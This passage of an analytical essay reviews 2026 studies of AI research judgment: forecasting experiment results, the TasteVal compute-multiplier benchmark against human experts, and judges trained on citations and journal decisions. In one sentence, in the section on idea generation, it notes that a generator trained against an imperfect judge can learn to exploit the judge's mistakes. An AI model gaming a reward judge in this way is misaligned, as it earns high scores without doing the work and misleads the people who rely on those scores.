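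Reasoning before answering can still help. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two machine learning programs would score higher. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.3% of the time when it reasoned first and 55.9% when it answered directly. The failures above came from copying explanations of doubtful quality. Explanations that experts wrote before seeing the results, with the wrong ones marked, would be a much better test of whether their judgment can be put into words, but none of these studies used them.

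### Predicting the size of the effect

A researcher who can run only a few experiments also wants to know how much each is likely to gain. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues tested whether language models can predict this, using eight past contests from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. For each contest, three language models each proposed and carried out four changes to a middling solution, then two further changes to each of the four results, which made 288 ideas in all. Excluding failed runs and unusable predictions left 269.

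Bansal and colleagues asked for ideas that would improve the score half the time and for reasonable-looking ideas that would worsen it the other half, so that the collection would include plenty of failures. Five models then predicted the new score from the contest, the existing code and score, and the proposed change. To compare results across contests, Bansal and colleagues divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the real changes in that contest.

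They judged the predictions mainly by *R*², the share of the variation in predictions that a straight-line relationship with the real results accounts for. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they lie exactly on a line. The last column of the table below is *R*² divided by the slope, calculated from their figures.

| Model | *R*² | Right direction | Predicted change per unit of real change (slope) | Real change per unit of predicted change |
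|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The best model accounted for about half the variation. This resembles a result in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), where models closed about half the gap between the error from simply repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

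Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large effects. When a change really improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show the same pattern. Suppose that the real change *Y* equals the prediction *X* plus an error unrelated to *X*. The slope of predictions against real changes is then

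Cov(*X*, *Y*)/Var(*Y*) = Var(*X*)/Var(*Y*) = *R*²

which is below 1 unless the predictions are perfect. A calibrated forecaster with an *R*² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49, and Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61. Its predictions were slightly too bold, if anything. When it predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the real improvement averaged about 0.8. Someone who uses these predictions to choose experiments should therefore shrink them, although the ideas that turn out to be breakthroughs will usually have beaten their forecasts.

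The 82% for direction also needs a baseline. The predictors weren't told whether the proposer was trying to help or harm, but they could often infer this from the idea. Judging by how often the ideas had the requested effect, someone who knew only the request would have been right at most about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 did better than that, but by less than a comparison with 50% suggests.

Some changes were also much easier to predict than others. In a contest to predict which requests for a free pizza succeeded, Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that marks whether the pizza giver's username is known, which presumably comes close to revealing the answer. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96 standard deviations, and the real gain was 2.75. In a contest to identify dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed multiplying the penalty on large weights by ten to worsen the score. Opus 5.5 predicted a loss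 of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00. Opus 5.5's *R*² ranged from 0.94 on one contest to 0.39 on the dog breeds, so a single average is a poor guide to how far to trust it on a new problem.

Each idea ran only once, on a small problem with a 15-minute limit, so part of the unexplained half may be random variation that no forecaster could predict. Bansal and colleagues did not ask human experts to make the same predictions, so their study shows that models can partly predict the results of small experiments, but not whether they do so better or worse than researchers.

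### Reading ten proposals and running one

*R*² also determines how much a forecaster gains by choosing among many ideas. Bansal and colleagues state that under a simple Gaussian model, the idea with the highest prediction beats the average idea by √*R*² times as much as the best idea does, on average. They omit the derivation, which is short.

Measure predictions *X* and real gains *Y* in standard deviations from their averages, and let *r* be the correlation between them, so that *r* = √*R*² when good predictions go with good results. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, then

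*Y* = *rX* + √(1 − *r*²) ε

where ε is a standard normal variable unrelated to *X*. Now take *n* independent candidates and run the one with the largest *X*. Call the average of the largest of *n* standard normal draws *m*(*n*). The chosen candidate has an average *X* of *m*(*n*). Its average ε is zero, because the choice depended only on *X*. Its average real gain is therefore *r* × *m*(*n*). A perfect forecaster would always pick the largest *Y* and gain *m*(*n*), so the imperfect one gets the fraction *r* = √*R*² of that.

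| Candidates | Perfect forecaster | *R*² = 0.49 (Opus 5.5) | *R*² = 0.13 (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

Running only the candidate that Opus 5.5 ranks highest out of ten would gain 0.7 × 1.54 = 1.08 standard deviations, slightly more than the 1.03 gained by running four random candidates and keeping the best. With 100 candidates, running its top pick would be about as good as keeping the best of 15 or 16 random runs. Kimi K3's forecasts are poor, but running its top pick from ten would still be about as good as keeping the best of two random runs.

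Even modest intuition matters when experiments are expensive. A researcher whose predictions account for only half the variation in results still gets 70% of the gain that perfect foresight would provide, and her judgment becomes more valuable as the number of ideas she can consider grows.

The calculation probably overstates the models' benefit, though. Bansal and colleagues widened the spread of results by asking for harmful ideas, which nobody proposes in real research. If the predictable part of the variance is half as large among serious proposals and the unpredictable part stays the same, *R*² falls from 0.49 to 0.245/(0.245 + 0.51), or about 0.32. The gain from choosing among ten then falls from 1.08 to about 0.76 of the original standard deviations. Real gains are also not normally distributed. Most of the changes in the study did very little and a few did a lot, so the benefit depends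 heavily on whether the forecaster recognizes those few.

### From pairs to a list

The derivation also shows a weakness of tests that use pairs. They don't measure how much better one idea is than the other, so a judge earns the same credit for spotting a breakthrough as for separating two nearly equal ideas. Someone with fifteen proposals and one free machine mainly needs to find a very good proposal.

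Zheng and colleagues tested how well a model picks the best program as the number of candidates grows. They collected 18,438 pairs of programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks. On a sample of programs from these tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two 61.3% of the time, the best of three 43.4%, the best of four 35.0% and the best of five 31.1%. They take this drop as a sign that the model can't discriminate well beyond pairs. But the accuracy of random choice falls proportionally more, from 50% to 20%, so the model went from 1.2 times the chance rate with two candidates to about 1.6 times with five.

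Under the same Gaussian assumptions, a judge whose predictions correlate with the results at *r* picks the better of two random candidates with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. The model's 61.5% accuracy on the full set of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Using predictions with that correlation to choose one of ten candidates would gain 0.54 standard deviations over a random pick, roughly as much as making one extra run by testing two random candidates and keeping the better one. This conversion is rough because Zheng and colleagues discarded ambiguous pairs, and it does not apply to scores that require the right answer in both orders.

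Even running the experiment doesn't always identify the better program. When Zheng and colleagues ran both programs, the one with the higher validation score did better on the final test in only 72.2% of pairs. The model's predictions, made in a few seconds of reading, improved on chance by about half as much as these validation scores, which took hours of computing.

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used such forecasts inside a research agent. They had found language models unreliable at predicting exact scores, so they asked only for comparisons. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs. A language model compared them two at a time in a knockout tournament, using the scores of earlier programs as a guide, and the agent ran only the winner. They tested this on 20 machine learning tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU per attempt.

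| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reading them | 0.711 |
| By reading them after small pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By the validation scores of all 15 | 0.748 |
| By the test scores of all 15 | 0.759 |

On this scale, 1 is the best published result. For the last two rows, Foster and colleagues ran every candidate but counted only the running time of the one the agent kept. This isn't a real option in practice, but it shows how much an agent could gain from better choices. Reading alone captured about 40% of the possible improvement from validation scores, and pilot experiments raised this to about 70%. With either method, the agent matched the unguided agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

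Careful researchers run pilots like these when they don't trust their intuition, but the pilots used up some of the 24 hours, so the agent that ran them made slower progress at first. Even choosing by the final test scores at every step would have raised the average only to 0.759, because a judge can only pick from the 15 candidates, all written by the same language model.

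## Experts and models choosing experiments on a fixed compute budget

A researcher thinks up her own candidate experiments, runs one, and uses the result to decide what to try next, perhaps fifty times, rather than choosing once from a finished list. Someone who forecasts single results well could still do this badly, for example by misreading the third result and spending a week on the wrong idea.

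TasteVal, the October 2026 benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn, scores a whole sequence of experiments. It gives people and language models the same research problem and compute budget, then compares how far they get. Because TasteVal fixes the problem in advance, it tests only experimental judgment, the skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

### A researcher who may not touch the code

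Jaffe and Sherburn separate choosing experiments from coding them, because a good experimenter who writes buggy code can get the same score as a weak one who writes correct code. The Researcher, who may be a person or a model, decides what to run and describes it in words. The Coder, an AI agent, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. Every Researcher directs the same Coder, which uses Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether a person or a model wrote the description.

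The Coder must not add its own judgment. If a description omits something important, the Coder has to mark the experiment as failed instead of guessing what the Researcher wanted. It may not run extra variants, explain a result or suggest what to try next. Another model reads each description first and sends it back if it is too vague or dictates the code.

The eight tasks are private so that future models can't train on them. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) mentions tasks on data curation, model training and resistance to adversarial instructions. Jaffe and Sherburn published one example, in which the Researcher has to select 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is that model's average error on new text,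 with each language counting equally.

An obvious first experiment gives every language the same share, about 55.5 million tokens. But the pool contains only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model would train on all the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher must then decide whether the repetition still helps, whether to remove spam when there is so little text, and whether the order of the pages matters. She could test any of these, but each test uses GPU time.

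She has 120 hours in total, including 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The 40 hours run down only while the GPU is busy, so thinking and reading count only against the 120-hour total. She sees a validation score for each attempt but never the test score, and her result is the test score of the attempt she selects at the end.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task. According to Exame, the experts had worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft Research. The baseline for each task is the best expert attempt, so it is harder to match than a typical expert's result.

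### Judgment measured in GPU hours

The compute multiplier expresses experimental judgment as a saving in compute:

*M* = (compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score) / (compute the tested researcher needs to reach it)

If the expert needed 40 GPU hours to reach a certain score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a model never reaches the expert's score, the multiplier compares the GPU hours each needed to reach the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts needed about 7% of its budget, or 2.8 hours, to match the score it reached in 40.

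The imaginary judge found 3.3 successes in 50 runs, while random choice needed about 167 runs to find as many. By the same measure, her multiplier over random choice is 167/50, or about 3.3. *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, an earlier essay, also describes taste as a multiplier on compute, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from each GPU hour.

The multiplier becomes less informative when two researchers perform very differently. Once a model passes the experts' best score, comparing it with them shows how quickly it reached that score but not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) is closest to it in time. To convert between two references, they use models that can be compared with both. Opus 5.5 came out after Opus 5.0, so they compared it with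 Opus 5.0 and converted the resulting multiplier into expert units. The conversion rate between two references varied up to ninefold across tasks.

### Results

The last two columns below show the final test score, scaled so that a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1, and the average number of experiments proposed per run.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed |
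|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
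| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model whose interval lies entirely above 1 in the standard setup. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, most of which was salary.

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The calculation also treats the experts' results as fixed. Resampling the tasks captures some of the luck in who worked on each one, but hiring ten experts per task instead of about three would probably have raised the baseline on all eight. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large spread among the experts, so the number of experts matters more. They are more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's multiplier.

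### Efficiency speeds up while final scores do not

From June 2023 to December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14.0 months. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that December, it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores instead fit a single trend throughout, doubling every 14.6 months (8.4 to 29.8).

Both can be true because a researcher's progress slows as she approaches the best achievable score. Suppose an expert reaches 0.80 after 5 GPU hours, 0.90 after 10, 0.96 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that reaches 0.90 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 10/40 = 0.25. A slightly later model that reaches 0.96 in the same time has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that reaches 1.00 has a multiplier of 1. From the first model to the third, the multiplier quadruples while the final score rises by 11%.

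In general, let *C*(*s*) be the compute the expert needs to reach a score *s*. A model that finishes below the expert after 40 hours has *M* = *C*(*s*)/40, so

d ln *M*/d*t* = (d ln *C*/d*s*) × (d*s*/d*t*)

The first factor is how much harder it gets for the expert to gain another point, which increases as the expert's curve flattens. The second is how fast final scores improve from one model to the next. The multiplier can therefore accelerate even when final scores improve at a steady pace.

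From o1 to GPT-5.2, the multiplier grew fourfold and the final score about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier grew about eightfold, but the final score grew only 1.6-fold. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results with smaller budgets, which removes the flat end of the curve, the two trends moved closer together. The multiplier took longer to double, while the final score doubled every 10.5 months with only 5 GPU hours, instead of every 14.6.

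Some of the acceleration may therefore come from the models' current position on the curve rather than from their judgment improving faster. Jaffe and Sherburn tried many variations of the analysis, such as changing the references and dropping the newest models, and the median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. That makes a statistical accident unlikely, but every variation measured progress in compute saved. The saving is real for a laboratory short of GPUs, but the figure does not show that the quality of models' judgment doubles every three months. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark cited the benchmark as one reason he now expects self-improving AI to become possible in 2027 instead of 2028.

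Newer models seem to have become better at making progress late in a run, as well as at getting started quickly. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after 30 GPU hours in 21% of its runs, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1. Older models such as o1 typically found one solution that worked and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its hyperparameters.

### The experts measured the noise first

In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs. Later, they ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. The models mostly lacked this habit. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices.

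Skipping this check can mislead a researcher. If she tries twenty changes that have no effect, the best run will still beat the average by about 1.9 standard deviations of the random variation. She will probably adopt that change and test her next ideas on top of it.

The experts also usually changed one thing per experiment and proposed about twice as many experiments as the best models. Fable 5.1 combined several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through, except when the program had a bug. Experts canceled an average of 5.4 experiments per run, compared with 0.6 for Fable 5.1 and 1.6 for Opus 5.5. An expert who watches the training curves and stops a hopeless run early saves compute, and this may be the study's clearest sign of practiced judgment. However, experts canceled more partly because they started more experiments, and nobody has checked whether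 the canceled ones would have failed.

Measuring the noise, by contrast, doesn't take intuition. It is the kind of good experimental practice that Rahimi and Recht asked for in 2017, and a supervisor can teach it in an afternoon. The models also matched or beat the best experts without doing it. Skipping this step may do less harm on TasteVal than elsewhere, since Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have low-noise scoring. The experts' habit of measuring noise would be more useful on a problem where the score varies a lot between runs.

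### No inventions from either side

Jaffe and Sherburn also had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes by originality. A "Tuned" submission follows an existing recipe. A "Composed" submission combines published components in a new way, and a "Modified" one changes the structure of at least one published component. An "Invented" submission has a structural component that does not exist in the literature.

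None of the 540 was classified as Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 individual experiments from the most successful runs, including those that failed. None of the experts' submissions was Invented either; 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified.

The absence of inventions is much stronger evidence about models than about experts, because there were 540 model submissions and only 24 expert runs. If one in a hundred model submissions contained an invention, the chance of finding none in 540 would be less than 1%. Even if experts invented something in one run out of ten, there would still be about an 8% chance of seeing no inventions in 24 runs.

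The bar is also high. Shazeer put an existing kind of gate into an existing design and tried several known functions in it, so his gated networks would probably count as Composed or Modified, yet they became the usual choice for open language models. A researcher can show excellent judgment in choosing which known parts to combine, and the models' results are consistent with this. Most submissions from runs with a multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, while most in every higher group were Composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, with at most one in 30 for any earlier model.

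Forty GPU hours and a visible score also discourage invention, because a known technique that will probably help is a safer choice than an untested idea. The absence of inventions therefore shows how people and models behave under these conditions, but it is weaker evidence of what either could do with a year and no leaderboard.

### When nobody supplies the score

With a visible validation score, the Researcher can see after every experiment whether she is making progress. On many real problems she has to build such a measure herself, and it is often imperfect. To see how much the models depended on the score, Jaffe and Sherburn prepared versions of four tasks without a visible score. They told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and gave them no validation data.

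| Model | Multiplier with the score | Multiplier without it | Share kept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 49% (19–104%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 | 40% (13–110%) |

The multipliers roughly halved, but with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run, both models built their own test data. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data would look like and collected public data to match. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 seems to have had better judgment about what to measure.

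The experts did not attempt the versions without a score, so the multipliers for those versions compare models that had no score with people who had one. Experts would probably also have done worse without it. It would be useful for studying human intuition to know whether they would have lost more or less than half their efficiency, because a person with a good sense of what matters should have the largest advantage over a model when no score is available.

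### Forecasts behind the choices

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not need to use compute to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately on 1,173 experiments from 120 of the runs. They gave a model the task, a description of an experiment, and the descriptions and scores of earlier experiments in the same run, then asked it to predict the new experiment's validation score.

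They divided each prediction's error by the average change between consecutive earlier scores in that run. If the earlier scores were 3.50, 3.44 and 3.42, the changes were 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. Predicting 3.40 when the real score was 3.38 is an error of 0.02, or 0.5 after the division. An error of 1 means the prediction missed by as much as the score typically changed. They capped each error at 2 so that a few very bad predictions could not dominate the average.

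Forecasting by repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608. No forecaster can reach zero, because the same experiment produces slightly different scores each time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the lowest achievable error at 0.211 by repeating 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. Models have closed half the gap between the two figures, which puts their error at about 0.41.

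Repeating the best score so far is as easy as repeating the last one, and has an error of only 0.561. Measured from that baseline, the models have closed about 43% of the gap to the estimated limit of 0.211. The true limit is somewhat higher because the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description, so the models would be a little closer to it than these percentages suggest.

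The forecasts have improved much more slowly than the compute multiplier. Their error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and if that trend continues, models would close 90% of the gap around October 2030. The trend would have reduced the error by only about 0.04 over the nine months in which the multiplier rose from 0.28 to 2.30. Small gains in forecasting may add up over two dozen successive choices, but it seems more likely that most of the multiplier's rise came from better candidate experiments, since a forecaster can only choose among the experiments that somebody has thought of.

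### More thinking, same experience

Tacit intuition is supposed to come from experience and work without deliberate reasoning. Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal bears on this because it varied how much Opus 5.0 reasoned while keeping its weights, and so everything it had learned in training, the same. The model's compute multiplier was 0.58 at low effort, 0.97 at medium effort and 1.29 at maximum effort.

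They then made the model think even longer in a version they call Super-Think, which did not let it sit idle while an experiment ran until it had produced 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output. On the six tasks in this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at ordinary maximum effort, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, meaning no improvement. It searched the literature much more widely, commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, and listed in advance the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Nanda advises people who want to develop taste to write down their predictions.

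A model therefore seems able to do much of what TasteVal measures through explicit work. This contrasts with Wang and colleagues' forecasting study, where raising a model's reasoning effort barely improved its predictions. Careful thought may help more in planning a sequence of experiments than in guessing one result because the planner can read papers, compare earlier runs and notice conflicting results. The finding doesn't show that people's judgment works the same way, since an expert may decide at a glance what takes a model 200,000 tokens.

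### Is this taste?

The machine learning researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have objected that TasteVal measures optimization of a metric rather than taste. The disagreement is partly about what "taste" means. *Research Taste Exercises*, a set of notes on developing the skill, defines research taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. By that definition, TasteVal does not measure taste, because it gives the Researcher a problem and a score. It does test what *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste* calls tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach a problem, as opposed to strategic taste, which is choosing the problem.

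Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They state that the benchmark does not test the ability to pick problems worth solving, and that their forecasts are too optimistic if this ability improves more slowly than the skills they measure. They also write that progress so far has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. The trend may slow if further progress needs new ideas.

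The objection is strongest where the metric can replace some of the Researcher's own judgment. Every task has validation data from the same source as the test data, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. Someone who tries sensible variations and relies on the score will therefore make progress, much as Karpathy's agent did overnight. The halved multipliers without a score also support this, though they are uncertain.

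Optimizing a metric with 40 GPU hours requires judgment about which experiments to run. A Researcher who proposes 24 experiments has rejected many others, and the multiplier measures how well she chose compared with someone who had the same budget. The original claim about trial and error was about this kind of work, and so was the reply that experts know which changes to try. TasteVal tests that reply directly, and on its tasks the best experts no longer lead models. It does not test the belief that good researchers have a feel for which problems matter.

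The tasks differ from work at a leading laboratory in other ways too. Each uses a single GPU and runs one experiment at a time, while a laboratory runs many large experiments in parallel and must commit to them before earlier results are in. Jaffe and Sherburn rated their tasks on a 16-point messiness scale from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. The average was 7.5, about twice the score of one of METR's own task collections. They note that they rated the tasks themselves, and that the features their tasks lack are among the most important in real research.

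### Experts away from their own systems

Jaffe and Sherburn designed new tasks so that no model could have memorized the answers, which also meant that no expert could have spent years working on them. If much of an expert's tacit skill is memory of earlier runs on her own system, that skill would help little with an unfamiliar problem and codebase.

The setup seems to have suited the experts poorly. The checking model rejected an average of 5.6 of each expert's proposals, compared with 0.5 of Opus 5.5's. Three quarters of these rejections were for descriptions that left out too much. At her own laboratory, an expert can ask a colleague to filter the data in the usual way, and the colleague knows what she means. Collins would call this relational tacit knowledge. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 GPU hours than in the first 10, so they did learn to spell this knowledge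 out.

Rejected proposals used no GPU time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not see them as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back. The Researcher can also use tacit skill by acting on a hunch she can't fully justify, even though the Coder requires everything in words. Her description is supposed to say why she wants the experiment as well as what to run, but a weak reason is not among the checking model's grounds for rejecting it.

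The experts could not read the code, try something quickly themselves or look through the data the Coder had produced, and they seem to have missed this direct contact with the work. All 24 questioned a separate model that could report on the Coder's progress, asking a median of 28 questions each. Models asked at least one question in 69% of their runs, with a median of four in those runs. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do its own coding, its multiplier hardly changed (0.80 instead of 0.84). They did not offer the experts the same option, and a person who learns by handling the system might have gained more from it.

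Better conditions might not have restored the experts' lead. Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear sign that a longer GPU budget would have done so. Exame reports the caution that these experts may not represent the most experienced researchers, but they worked at leading laboratories, and the baseline used only the best attempt on each task.

A fairer test of skill built up on one system would compare someone who has worked on a laboratory's own code for a year with a model that can read all her old logs, both working on that code. The closest case so far is Karpathy's nanochat, where an agent improved code that he had tuned by hand for months.

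## Learning research judgment from preferences and citations

TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, and no quick experiment can show that a problem was worth choosing. People who want to train a program to choose problems have mostly used records of what other researchers approve of, such as citations, editors' decisions on manuscripts and reviewers' ratings of proposals. But a paper may win approval because it is useful, its topic is fashionable or its authors are well known.

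### Predicting which paper gets cited

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define a paper's potential impact as all the citations it can expect over unlimited time:

*I*(*p*) = lim (*N* → ∞) Σ E[*c*ₜ(*p*)], summed over years *t* = 1 to *N*

Here *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations paper *p* receives in year *t*. Nobody can observe this total, so they used citations to date. From 2.1 million preprints published through 2024, they made 720,341 pairs. Both papers in a pair came from the same narrow subject and about the same time, because citation habits differ between fields and older papers have had longer to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the more cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 20 and 10 citations qualifies, but one with 108 and 100 fails the 30% requirement. About 83% of the pairs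 were in physics and 10% in computer science.

The judge is a language model that reads two titles and abstracts with their dates, writes out some reasoning, and names the paper it expects to have more citations. During training it answered each pair eight times. A right answer earned a reward *r* of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, and the program compared each reward with the average for the eight:

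*A* = (*r* − mean)/(standard deviation)

If six of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a value of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the pair contributes nothing to the judge's training.

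Tong and colleagues tested the judge on 1,000 pairs of papers that were not in the training data and had larger citation gaps. They also required the judge to choose correctly with the papers shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, all fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
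| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at a machine learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

Some of what the judge learned carries over to papers it had not seen. Its gain in physics fell from 16.8 points to 6.5 when it trained only on computer science, but that training set was also about a tenth the size.

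Some of the gain has little to do with judgment. A much smaller model with 1.5 billion weights went from 5.3% to 61.9%. It could only have scored so far below random guessing by mostly choosing the same position regardless of which paper was there, and training had to correct this bias before it could improve the model's judgment of papers. General models also do well without special training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test, close enough to the trained judge that the difference could easily be chance, and scored higher in computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%. It may have memorized which older papers became famous. Memorization can't explain all of the trained judge's gains, because they persisted on papers published after its base model was released.

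Author fame doesn't seem to explain the gains either. The judge never saw authors' names. Tong and colleagues also tested it on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same professor, and on 245 pairs with very similar topics, and training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points.

The row on online attention makes the result harder to interpret. The judge predicted this score, which counts mentions in places such as news stories, blogs and social media, about as well as it predicted citations. This could be because the judge recognizes important work, which gets talked about, or because it has learned which topics people like to talk about. The test on 2025 papers can't distinguish these explanations, because it used citation counts from July 2026, when the oldest of those papers had been out for about 19 months. It shows that the judge can predict a paper's early reception, but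 the definition of impact was about the long run.

### Ideas that only other models have rated

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes several follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. Eight ideas would need 28 comparisons, and an idea that beat five of the other seven would get a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71. Training makes the generator more likely to write ideas like the winners. With this method, the judge doesn't have to give each idea an absolute score, which is much harder than saying which of two is better.

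After training on 4,000 papers, the larger generator wrote ideas for 200 new papers. Three other language models compared each idea with one from the same generator before training, and a majority preferred the trained generator's idea 81.5% of the time. For papers published after the training period, the figure was 83.0%.

Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that was not trained on citations, and the resulting generator still won 73.0% and 70.5% of its comparisons. Most of the improvement over an even split therefore came from rewarding whatever an ordinary language model prefers, rather than from citations. The final raters were also language models and may share those preferences.

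Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas, and they suggest implementing some of them in future work. Until someone does, the win rates show only that the generator learned to write abstracts that language models rate as promising. A generator trained against an imperfect judge can also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, for example by using words that usually appear in highly cited abstracts.

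### Journal editors as teachers

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to using citations as labels because they build up over years, depend partly on the journal and the authors' connections, and are unavailable to a reviewer who has to decide now. They instead trained models on which journals had accepted a paper.

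Each published article was rewritten as a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. In management research, experts sorted 19 journals into four tiers of prestige, and the judge had to name the tier of the journal that published each article. The test had 30 pitches from each tier, so random guessing scores 25% on average. The human experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers rated the same pitches.

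| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| 11 untrained reasoning models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Best untrained model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journal decisions | 59.2% |

The best model was small, with 4 billion weights, and was trained on 4,479 examples. The majority votes leave out tied pitches, so the comparison is slightly inexact, but the gap is large. Models trained the same way in seven other social sciences scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

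The untrained models are better at judging ideas than the table suggests. Gong and colleagues also showed some models two pitches at once and asked which was better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 improved from 76.0% before training to 84.3% after it. The untrained models could therefore rank the pitches fairly well but misplaced the boundaries between tiers. Six of the 11 never used the lowest tier. The experts similarly agreed moderately about which pitches were better but hardly at all about the exact tier. Much of what the models learned from training was probably where management journals draw the lines between tiers.

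Labels alone worked better than reasoning, as they did for the models trained on experimental results. Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before it answered, and it scored 40.3%. They take this as a sign that the judgment is tacit and transfers better through examples than through stated reasons. The result may also reflect a weakness in that training setup.

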